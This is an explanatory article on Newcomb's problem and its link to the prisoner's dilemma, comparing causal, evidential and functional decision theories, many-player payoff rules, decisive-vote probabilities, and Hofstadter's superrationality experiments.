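# Cooperation without communication in many-player versions of Newcomb's problem

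## Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcomes. A player faces two boxes of money, which a predictor has filled according to a forecast of what the player will choose. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both act selfishly than if neither does. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that these are the same puzzle. On his account, a prisoner's dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems in which each player's choice determines what is in the other player's box.

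Lewis's game has two players, but it can be extended to any number, with the contents of each player's boxes depending on what the others do. Suppose the players all know the rule and know about one another, but cannot talk, sign a contract or watch each other choose. Can each of them, thinking alone, find a good reason to make the choice that is best if everyone makes it? The answer depends on disputed questions about rational choice that are easiest to see with one player, and then with two.

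### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record has studied the player. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this, and nobody touches the boxes after the prediction.

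The player gets the opaque box either way, so the only choice is whether to take the thousand too. Philosophers usually call taking it "two-boxing" and leaving it "one-boxing".

| | Predictor expected the player to leave the thousand | Predictor expected the player to take the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **Player leaves the thousand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes the thousand** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

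The argument for leaving the thousand depends on the predictor's accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time. A player who leaves the thousand then has a 99% chance of getting the million, for an expected payoff of $990,000. A player who takes the thousand has a 99% chance of getting $1,000 and a 1% chance of getting $1,001,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000.

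The argument for taking the thousand is that the predictor has already finished, so the million is either in its box or not. In each column of the table, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one. So whatever the predictor did, the player gets $1,000 more by taking the thousand.

In 1974 Nozick set out both arguments for a general audience in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's response to readers' letters on the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured leaving the thousand and 37 favoured taking it; the rest proposed ways to cheat or rejected the problem as impossible. Many readers objected that a column-by-column comparison is fair only if the player's act carries no information about which column is true, and that in this problem it carries a great deal.

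Nozick answered with another case, in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to one in baseball. Becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so by the readers' rule he should play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the son does now can alter who his father was. He concluded that an act must influence the state of the world, not merely our estimate of it, before we can set aside the column-by-column argument. But he also warned that a clear case cannot settle a difficult one by itself, since whatever makes the difficult case difficult might also change the answer.

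Nozick thought it too simple to say, as some readers did, that people who take both boxes are trying to outwit the predictor. Someone who accepts the argument for taking both expects to go home with only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both is right.

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who gave a view favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

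### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, police hold two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and his accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

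Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and label the four possible payoffs T, R, P and S. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case considered and better in some. It strictly dominates if it does better in every case. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating in this game because a defector gets T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against another defector.

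A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing her move while everyone else's stays the same. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would get S instead of P. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because a cooperating player could always gain by defecting. She would get T instead of R if the other player cooperates, and P instead of S if the other player defects. The only equilibrium, mutual defection, is therefore worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

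To reach this result, each player needs to know only her own payoffs, but those payoffs must include everything she cares about. Neal states the usual assumptions that each player wants only money for herself, will never be in this situation again, fears no retaliation and has no reputation to protect. Someone who cared enough about the other player's winnings, or who expected a second round, would be playing a different game. Under Neal's assumptions, any reason to cooperate must come from the single choice itself.

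### Lewis's construction

Lewis began by giving the prisoners Newcomb's boxes. Each can reach out and take a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it, an act he called "ratting". A player who leaves the thousand gets no reward for doing so, but her partner receives a million in an opaque box. Each player's situation then meets three conditions:

1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
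2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if the other player leaves his thousand.

In Newcomb's problem, too, the player is offered a thousand and cannot influence whether she gets the million. The only apparent difference from the prisoner's dilemma is the condition for getting the million. In Newcomb's problem, she gets it if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis got from this condition to condition 3 by a series of small replacements.

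He started by removing the predictor. Making the prediction in advance is a good way to ensure that the choice cannot affect it, but condition 2 already requires that independence, so the prediction could also come during or after the choice. Nobody has to form a belief about the player either, since a computer could run some process and a machine could fill the box according to the result. The problem needs only a process whose outcome would justify predicting that the player leaves the thousand.

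Lewis thought the best process of this kind is simulation, which means making a replica of the player, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. In this version, the player gets her million if and only if her replica leaves its thousand. Lewis allowed the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it could be more or less reliable.

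The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. Replacing the replica with the other prisoner gives condition 3. This last replacement works only if the two prisoners are alike enough for one's choice to be evidence about the other's, though Lewis calculated that, with these sums of money, one choice need only predict the other slightly better than chance. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have both argued, however, that the two puzzles differ in ways that matter.

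The payoffs of Lewis's game are as follows.

| | Other player leaves the thousand | Other player takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **Player leaves the thousand** | $1,000,000 each | Player $0, other $1,001,000 |
| **Player takes the thousand** | Player $1,001,000, other $0 | $1,000 each |

So T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0, which satisfies the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, T > R > P > S. Leaving the thousand counts as cooperating, and taking it counts as defecting. More generally, if the large prize is m and the small prize is t, the payoffs are m + t, m, t and 0, and the order holds whenever m > t > 0.

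The payoff rule of such a game determines what each player's opaque box contains, based on the choices of all the players. In Lewis's game, a player's box holds the million exactly when the other player leaves the thousand. With three or more players, the rule has to specify how many of the others must leave their thousands, or which ones.

Neal uses a more down-to-earth story for the same table. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can authorise payments by their employer, but neither can pay herself. Each authorises $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payment, a policy change lets each redirect her one payment to herself, but only up to $1,000. Each must decide separately whether to do so, and both are about to leave the country for good.

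The construction can also be pictured as two ordinary Newcomb games, with Alice and Sue in separate rooms, each with her own flawless predictor. They swap opaque boxes just before opening them. Sue therefore opens the box that is full exactly when Alice leaves her thousand, and Alice opens the box that is full exactly when Sue leaves hers. The payoffs are the ones in Lewis's table. In the ordinary problem, an accurate forecast of Alice's choice gives her a reason to leave the thousand. After the swap, even a perfect forecast of her choice doesn't benefit her, because Sue gets the box. Any reason for Alice to leave her thousand must now come from some connection between her choice and Sue's.

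### Three decision theories

That connection is closest when the players are exact copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who plays this game against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If they must choose alike, either both get a million or both get a thousand. Decision theorists still disagree about what the agent should do and about what she should hold fixed when she imagines each act.

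Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this as choosing the act a that maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility the agent would get if an outside intervention set her act to a and left everything that her act does not cause unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the chance q that the opaque box is full is therefore the same whichever act she considers. Leaving the thousand is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking it is worth $1,000 more, so she takes it whatever the value of q. The calculation is the same between copies, with q as the chance that the other copy leaves its thousand. She takes hers, her copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation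 with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce one.

The standard complaint against causal decision theory is that people who leave the thousand end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. That reply is harder to use in a prisoner's dilemma between copies, where there is no predictor to reward anyone and each player's million comes from the other player's act. The causal argument still applies, however, because an agent who left the thousand would have had $1,000 more by taking it, given what her copy did.

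Lewis, who published his own formulation of CDT in 1981, took the thousand in both games. He considered this rational no matter how alike the two prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice could affect whether she got the million. If he was right that the games are equivalent, a person should make the same choice with a like-minded partner as with a reliable predictor, but this doesn't show that she should cooperate. Lewis used the construction against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter, pointing out that prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

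Neal also defends taking the thousand, except when the predictor works by simulating the player's thoughts. The player then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. In that case even CDT favours leaving the thousand.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a player should choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on her choosing it. Sjölander writes this as maximising E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that her act is a. Under EDT, the chance of a full box differs between the two acts because each act is evidence about the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for leaving the thousand and $11,000 for taking it, as in the earlier argument for leaving it. Between exact copies, the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she leaves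 the thousand in both games. Cases like that of Nozick's son count against EDT, since on a plain reading of the theory he ought to play baseball. Some philosophers have refined EDT to avoid such results, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that two of the best-known refinements also lead a player to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The newer logical decision theories include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An agent who follows one of them chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. The Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* states the shared principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed functional decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledge similar ideas in earlier work by Gary Drescher, Wei Dai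 and others.

They explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they will give the same answer to the same sum, and it makes no sense to imagine one answer changing while the other stays the same. A reliable predictor, on their account, has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure. So when the agent imagines leaving the thousand, she also imagines that the predictor expected this and that the box is very probably full, and she leaves the thousand. Her twin in the prisoner's dilemma runs the same procedure, so she leaves the thousand there too.

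EDT leads to the same choices as functional decision theory in these two games, but the two theories differ in the case of Nozick's son. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an agent who follows functional decision theory treats her risk of cancer as the same whatever she decides, and she smokes. By the same reasoning, the son can become an academic.

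Cooperation is acausal when a player chooses it because her choice is evidence about the choices of players she cannot affect, or because it is logically tied to theirs. Two copies who leave their thousands for either reason cooperate acausally. The word "acausal" means only that the players have no causal effect on each other's choices. Nothing passes between the rooms, and by Lewis's condition 2, no player can influence her own million. Someone who leaves the thousand out of kindness, or to keep a promise, also cooperates, but not acausally.

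An agent can treat its choice as evidence about the other player's choice or as logically tied to it. The difference hardly matters between exact copies but can matter a good deal between strangers. Evidence comes in degrees, so one person's choice can be weak evidence about a stranger's. It is much harder to say when two people who merely think along similar lines are running the same decision procedure.

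## Payoff rules for many players

In Lewis's game, whether a player gets the million depends on one other person's choice. With more players, their choices can determine each player's payoff in many ways. Some payoff rules preserve the dilemma, while others give even a causal decision theorist a reason to leave the thousand.

Suppose there are n players. Each can take a sure $1,000 or leave it, and each also gets an opaque box worth up to $1,000,000. They choose separately, know the payoff rule and care only about their own money. Here are four possible rules:

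- (a) Proportional: each other player who leaves the thousand adds $1,000,000/(n − 1) to a player's box.
- (b) All others: a player's box holds the million if every other player leaves the thousand. Otherwise it is empty.
- (c) Everyone: a player's box holds the million if every player, including her, leaves the thousand. Otherwise it is empty.
- (d) Majority: every box holds the million if more than half of the players leave the thousand. Otherwise every box is empty.

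Under each rule, every player gets $1,000,000 if all leave the thousand and $1,000 if all take it. With two players, rules (a) and (b) both give Lewis's game. Rules (c) and (d) are also the same as each other, because more than half of two players is both of them. With three or more players, all four rules differ.

### When a player's own choice cannot affect her box

Under rules (a) and (b), the contents of a player's box depend only on what the others do. Whatever they choose, she gets $1,000 more by taking the thousand, so taking it strictly dominates leaving it, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to take it. The same is true of any rule that meets Lewis's condition 2, that nothing a player does affects whether she gets the million.

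With 101 players, someone who leaves the thousand under rule (a) gives up $1,000 and adds $10,000 to each of 100 other boxes. This is close to the public goods game, in which players can each pay into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and all players share it equally, whether or not they paid in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who contributes loses the same amount however many others do. Unlike a player who leaves the thousand under rule (a), she gets back a small part of her own contribution. Bovens (2015), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Voting Game*, gives littering as an everyday example of such a dilemma. However many other people litter, each person would rather litter than carry empty beer cans home, but each can left behind makes the town less pleasant for everyone.

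Rule (b) is harsher. If one player out of 101 takes the $1,000, she gets $1,001,000 and the other 100 get nothing. If two or more take it, every box is empty, and anyone who left the $1,000 gets nothing.

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes free riders, who benefit from other people's contributions without contributing, from "foul dealers", who benefit themselves by hurting others. The Encyclopedia's example of foul dealing is a group of equally qualified applicants for one job. An applicant who lies can guarantee getting the job, but destroys everyone else's chances. A lone taker under rule (b) does much the same. Under rule (a), a lone taker is a free rider, because she gains from the others' cooperation without cooperating herself. She costs each of them $10,000, but they still get $990,000 each, far more than if everyone had defected.

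By some definitions, rule (b) does not create a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Thomas Schelling and Per Molander both require each player's payoff and the total payoff to rise with the number of cooperators. Rule (a) meets these requirements, because each player who switches from taking the thousand to leaving it raises the total by $999,000. Rule (b) does not, because once two others have taken the thousand, a player who leaves hers helps nobody and loses $1,000. But a player faces the same problem under both rules. Taking the thousand always pays her more, yet everyone would be better off if nobody took it. If she cares only about her own money, she needs acausal reasoning to justify leaving it.

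### When everyone must leave the thousand

Rule (c) differs from rule (b) only in also counting the player's own choice, so taking the thousand no longer dominates. If all the others leave the thousand, she gets $1,000,000 by leaving hers and $1,000 by taking it, because taking it empties her box. If anyone else takes the thousand, her box is empty whatever she does, so she gets $1,000 by taking hers and nothing by leaving it.

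This is a many-player stag hunt, a game named after a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which everyone defects, and all the players prefer the first. The Encyclopedia suggests that the many-player form fits cases where one person can ruin things for everyone, such as a lake that a single polluter would spoil or an investigation that a single leak would thwart.

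Under rule (c), a causal decision theorist can leave the thousand without treating her choice as evidence about the others' choices, because taking it can now cause her to lose the million. She should leave it if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the others will leave theirs. If 100 others choose independently, each of them has to be about 93% likely to leave the thousand for the chance to be that high. If they each toss a coin, the chance that they all leave it is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Her choice therefore depends on whether she can trust the others enough, a question that game theorists study under the name of risk dominance.

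### When a majority must leave the thousand

Rule (d) comes from *newcomb's altruism* (2012), a game that an anonymous user posted on the discussion site LessWrong. Everyone on Earth chooses between taking one box and taking two. If a predictor called Omega expected most people to take one box, everyone gets $1,000,000. Anyone who takes both also gets $1,000, whatever Omega predicted. The post specifies an odd number of people to prevent a tie. Partway through, its author drops the prediction and proposes counting the choices before deciding whether to put the money in the box.

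That change makes a big difference to a causal decision theorist. If Omega has already made the prediction, no player can affect it, and taking the thousand strictly dominates, as under rules (a) and (b). With one player, this version is Newcomb's problem. Neal's exception for predictors that simulate people's thoughts would apply here too.

If the organiser counts the choices instead, a player's own choice is part of the count. Suppose there are 101 players. If exactly 50 of the others leave the thousand, she gets $1,000,000 by leaving hers and only $1,000 by taking it. In every other case, she gets $1,000 more by taking it. A causal decision theorist could therefore have reason to leave the thousand when the choices are counted and take it when they are predicted, even if Omega never made a mistake, so that both versions always paid the same for the same set of choices.

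When the organiser counts the choices, a player's own choice can determine whether the box is full. A table with one column for a full box and another for an empty box leaves out this case, and taking the thousand is $1,000 better in both columns. The Encyclopedia corrects a similar table for what it calls the voting game, in which a group gets some benefit only if enough members contribute at some sacrifice to themselves. The corrected table has a separate column for the case where the others are exactly one contributor short, and there it is better to contribute.

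The table below compares the rules for three players. The middle columns show how much a player gains or loses by leaving the thousand instead of taking it, and the last column lists the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.

| Rule | Both others leave | One other leaves | Neither leaves | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(a) Proportional** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | All take |
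| **(b) All others** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | All take |
| **(c) Everyone** | +$999,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | All leave, or all take |
| **(d) Majority, predicted** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | All take |
| **(d) Majority, counted** | −$1,000 | +$999,000 | −$1,000 | Two leave and one takes, or all take |

Bovens builds a similar set of three-player games by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and reversing a player's preference in a single case. The game becomes a stag hunt if she prefers to cooperate when both others do, a voting game if she prefers to cooperate when exactly one of them does, and a game of chicken if she prefers to cooperate only when neither does. A rule that filled the boxes if at least one player left the thousand would produce a game of this last type, called a volunteer's dilemma. One commenter on *newcomb's altruism* mentioned the volunteer's dilemma as a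 guide to the problem.

Voting games also describe public goods, such as bridges, that are useless until enough people have paid for them. Bovens argues that they fit many shared pastures and fields too. In Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), each herdsman gets all the profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the pasture, so the herdsmen keep adding animals until they ruin it. People often treat this as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Bovens thinks that older stories of the same kind, including ones told by Aristotle and David Hume, are closer to voting games. His general version has a critical zone in which one more contribution is worth making. A contribution achieves too little below this zone and isn't needed above it.

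In a voting game, universal cooperation is slightly wasteful. If 51 of the 101 players leave the thousand and 50 take it, everyone still gets the million, and the 50 takers get an extra $1,000 each. This outcome is also an equilibrium, because each of the 51 would lose her million by switching. But players who cannot communicate cannot agree on which 50 should take the thousand.

### The chance of being decisive

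Let p be the probability that the other players split evenly. When the organiser counts the choices, a player who leaves the thousand gains $999,000 with probability p and loses $1,000 otherwise. Her expected gain is

p × $999,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

A causal decision theorist should therefore leave the thousand whenever p is greater than 1 in 1,000.

The simplest assumption is that every other player tosses a fair coin. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) gives the standard calculation. With 2j other voters, the probability of an even split is (2j)!/(j!)² × (1/2)^(2j), which is close to √(2/(πN)) when the number of voters N is large. With 100 others, the probability is about 8%. The chance of being decisive is worth about $80,000 to a player, eighty times what she gives up, so even under CDT she should leave the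 thousand. With 8 billion others, the probability is about 0.0000089 and the chance is worth about $9, so under CDT she should take it. CDT's recommendation changes at about 637,000 players.

These figures depend heavily on the coins being fair. *casting the decisive vote*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the same model gives very different answers for large elections if each voter has a 50.5% chance of choosing one side rather than 50%. In the 8-billion-player game, the probability of an even split would then be a decimal point followed by more than 170,000 zeros. The game with 100 others is much less sensitive, and CDT still favours leaving the thousand if each of them has a known chance of between about 36% and 64% of leaving it.

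A player is unlikely to know exactly which way the others lean, and this uncertainty matters more than the coin tosses. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n, as the number of voters n grows. They say the chance is generally about 1/n multiplied by the probability density of an even split, which measures how strongly forecasts of the vote concentrate around 50%. If a player thinks every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the density is 1 and her chance of being decisive is about 1/n. That chance is worth about $10,000 in the smaller game, still ten times the thousand, but only about one-eightieth of a cent in the 8-billion-player game. Given these beliefs,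 CDT recommends that she leave the thousand only if there are fewer than about 1,000 players.

*Casting the decisive vote* also gives a lower limit for the chance of being decisive, assuming only that the player's forecast of the vote has a single peak. If the less likely result has probability u, her chance of being decisive is at least 2u/n. With 100 others, this is more than 1 in 1,000 as long as u is above about 5%. So in the smaller game, the causal case for leaving the thousand requires only some real doubt about whether the boxes will be full, not the coin tosses.

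But if all the players conclude that they should leave the thousand, nobody is decisive, and each would do better to take it. The commenter who mentioned the volunteer's dilemma also suggested mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with particular probabilities. In one equilibrium of the 101-player game, each player leaves the thousand with a probability of about 64.5%. The chance that the 100 others split evenly is then exactly 1 in 1,000, so no player can gain by changing her strategy. The boxes are full more than 99.8% of the time, and each player expects about $998,900.

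In the random equilibrium, players get only about $1,100 less than they would if they all left the thousand, and they can reach this equilibrium without communication or acausal reasoning. However, causal reasoning alone doesn't explain why they would settle on it instead of the equilibrium in which everyone takes the thousand. With more than about 637,000 players, the random equilibrium no longer exists, because the chance of an even split is less than 1 in 1,000 even if every player flips a fair coin.

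### Very large groups

When there are billions of players, counting the choices is much like predicting them. The Encyclopedia remarks that defection then "almost dominates" cooperation, since a player can reason that her contribution will be futile if few others contribute and unnecessary if many do. Neal considers a referendum that passes only if more than half of eligible voters vote yes. If a voter ignores the tiny chance that she will tip the result, her choice is linked to the outcome only as evidence about other people. Under EDT, she can then have reason to vote, because her decision is evidence that people like her will also vote. Under CDT, she should stay at home, and Neal agrees.

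Neal also describes an election in which EDT has a stranger implication. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservatives. She thinks her decision about whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what everyone else will do. If she votes, she should expect more conservatives to vote, so according to EDT she should stay at home. This problem doesn't arise under rule (d), where every player who leaves the thousand makes the million more likely for everyone. But Neal's example shows that a player's choice may be evidence about only some of the other players.

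Altruism can also justify leaving the thousand. Neal cites an argument by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) that voters who care about other people have good reason to vote even in large elections, because the total benefit grows as fast as the chance of being decisive shrinks. The same is true of *newcomb's altruism*. If a player has a 1/n chance of winning $1,000,000 for each of n people, the expected total is $1,000,000, however many people there are. She should leave the thousand if she values a dollar for someone else at more than a tenth of a cent. This is ordinary causal reasoning, though, and a player who cares only about her own money still needs an acausal reason to leave the thousand in a game of this size.

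The original post raises this possibility in a follow-up question: if the organiser has secretly made N copies of a player who means to take the thousand, how large must N be before she should leave it? One commenter guessed about 10 million, reasoning that $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000, so the copies should be about a thousandth of the population. This is roughly right if she thinks every split of the vote is equally likely. The probability that a block of identical voters changes the result then equals its share of the population, so among 8 billion people the block needs about 8 million members. If everyone else tosses a fair coin, a block of just over 110 is enough, because the count would almost always be within 150,000 votes of an even split.

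The player causes only her own vote in the block, so she has to reason acausally to count the other votes as a reason to leave the thousand. Another commenter pointed to Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, the assumption that equally rational players in a symmetric game reach the same answer and know that they will. If that assumption holds for everyone in the game, the block is the whole population.

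## The argument from symmetry

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality in two 1983 columns for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He thought that people who play a prisoner's dilemma only once and cannot communicate have a reason to cooperate, apart from kindness or guilt, if they all reason equally well and know it. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, credit the game theorist Anatol Rapoport with a similar argument in 1966.

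### The premises

Applied to the boxes games, the argument goes like this:

1. The game is symmetric. All the players have the same options, and the payoff rule treats them all alike.
2. All the players reason correctly, and they decide by reasoning alone.
3. Each player knows all this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.
4. The problem has one correct answer, as a sum in arithmetic does.
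5. So all the players will give the same answer. Either everyone leaves the thousand or everyone takes it.
6. Each player gets $1,000,000 if everyone leaves the thousand, and $1,000 if everyone takes it.
7. So the correct answer is to leave it.

Hofstadter used arithmetic to explain how people can agree without influencing one another. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 will get 39. If the girl first gets 49 and then finds her mistake, she also changes her mind about what the boy has written, but nothing on his paper changes. In the same way, a player who switches from taking the thousand to leaving it should change what she expects the others to do. Hofstadter thought this was true even if the others had already chosen and their answers were in sealed envelopes in front of her. The envelopes are like the opaque box in Newcomb's problem,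 since nothing she does can change what is inside.

A player might still hope to be the only one who takes the thousand. Hofstadter compared her to a music lover whose friend Jane has exactly the same taste. Two concerts are on at the same time, and the music lover would like to go to the better one while Jane goes to the other and tells her about it. She would trust Jane's report because they have the same taste, but for the same reason Jane will go to the better concert too.

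### What the players must know

A player who defects because defecting dominates needs to know only her own payoffs. The symmetry argument requires much more.

First, each player must know the whole payoff rule and know that it treats everyone alike. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, call a game symmetric if all the players have the same possible acts and, however they trade places, only who gets which payoff changes. The proportional, all-others, everyone and majority rules pass this test. But suppose three players sit in a circle, and each one's choice fills the box of the player on her left. If two of them trade places, who fills whose box changes, so the game fails the test. Yet all three seats are alike, and Hofstadter's reasoning seems to apply just as well. Tohmé and Viglizzo leave more general kinds of symmetry to later work.

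Second, the players must know a lot about one another as well as reason correctly. Suppose Alice and Sue both reason correctly, but Sue suspects that Alice will take the thousand whatever happens. Sue then has no reason to leave hers. If Alice knows about this suspicion, she can't expect Sue to leave her thousand, so Alice has no reason to leave hers either. The same thing happens if Alice only imagines that Sue is suspicious, or if Sue imagines that Alice imagines it. This is why the third premise has infinitely many levels. Game theorists call such knowledge common knowledge, and Hofstadter called a group of reasoners who depend on one another in this way superrational.

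Hofstadter's friend Robert Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game that shows how a small doubt about the other players can prevent cooperation. Twenty people from the same high school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes it, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. This is the everyone rule with smaller sums, so even a causal decision theorist can have reason to hold back. She needs more than a 10% chance that all 19 others will hold back. If they choose independently, each must be about 89% likely to do so.

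Hofstadter thought not pushing the button was obviously right. Wolf said he would push it even if the other players were all logicians. Hofstadter then saw how a player could talk herself into agreeing with Wolf. She thinks one of the twenty might waver, which makes her waver slightly. She realises the others are probably wavering for the same reason, so it now seems likely that somebody will push, and she decides to push first. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and noted that clever people would reach it faster than slow ones.

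### The letter game

Hofstadter tried out his argument on twenty friends. He sent each a letter asking for a single reply, C for cooperate or D for defect, which would count as that person's move in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. *Scientific American* supplied the money.

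If everyone cooperated, each player would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. The letter told the players to get as much money as they could for themselves, not to worry about beating the others, and not to consult anyone. It also asked them to give reasons for their choices.

Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and only six cooperated. Each defector got $43, made up of $30 from the six cooperators and $13 from the other defectors. Each cooperator got $15, which is less than the $19 that everyone would have got if all had defected. With two more cooperators, each cooperator would have got $21.

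Several defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons, knowing that button D always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation works in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's, and defected with regret.

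The cooperators' reasons disappointed Hofstadter even more. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. None of the cooperators' replies that Hofstadter printed used the symmetry argument.

Scott Buresh, who defected, was the player who came closest to it. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting against that many would pay about three times as much as cooperating. He was right on both counts, but he stopped treating his own mind as a guide to the others' choices when he made his final decision. As Hofstadter pointed out, a calculation that takes the number of other cooperators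 as given will favour defecting whatever the number is.

The game is weak evidence of what superrational players would do, because these players didn't meet the conditions. Hofstadter told the players in his letter that they were all about equally bright, but not that all of them would decide by reasoning alone, or that all of them knew this about the rest. He later wished he had added a paragraph to make this clear. The replies do show that bright people rarely find the argument by themselves.

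### Shared probabilities

Sometimes there is no single act that everyone should choose. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading thinkers who don't know who the others are. Each may send a telegram at no cost. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

If everyone sends a telegram, nobody wins, and if nobody sends one, nobody wins either. But the players can all give the same answer without all doing the same thing, if that answer is to roll a die. Suppose each of n players sends a telegram with probability p. A particular player wins if she sends one and the other n − 1 don't, so her chance of winning is

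p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

Tohmé and Viglizzo show that the chance that somebody wins is highest when each of the n players sends a telegram with probability 1/n. Each of the twenty players should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen face. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time. Each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning, which is worth about $19 million on average.

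A player whose die tells her not to send a telegram may be tempted to send one anyway. If the other nineteen obey their dice, she has a 38% chance of winning by cheating and no chance otherwise. Hofstadter replied that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. On his premises, if she would ignore a bad roll, everyone else would also ignore one, and twenty telegrams would arrive. For players with less willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and sends the telegram only if the roll calls for it, all in a single step.

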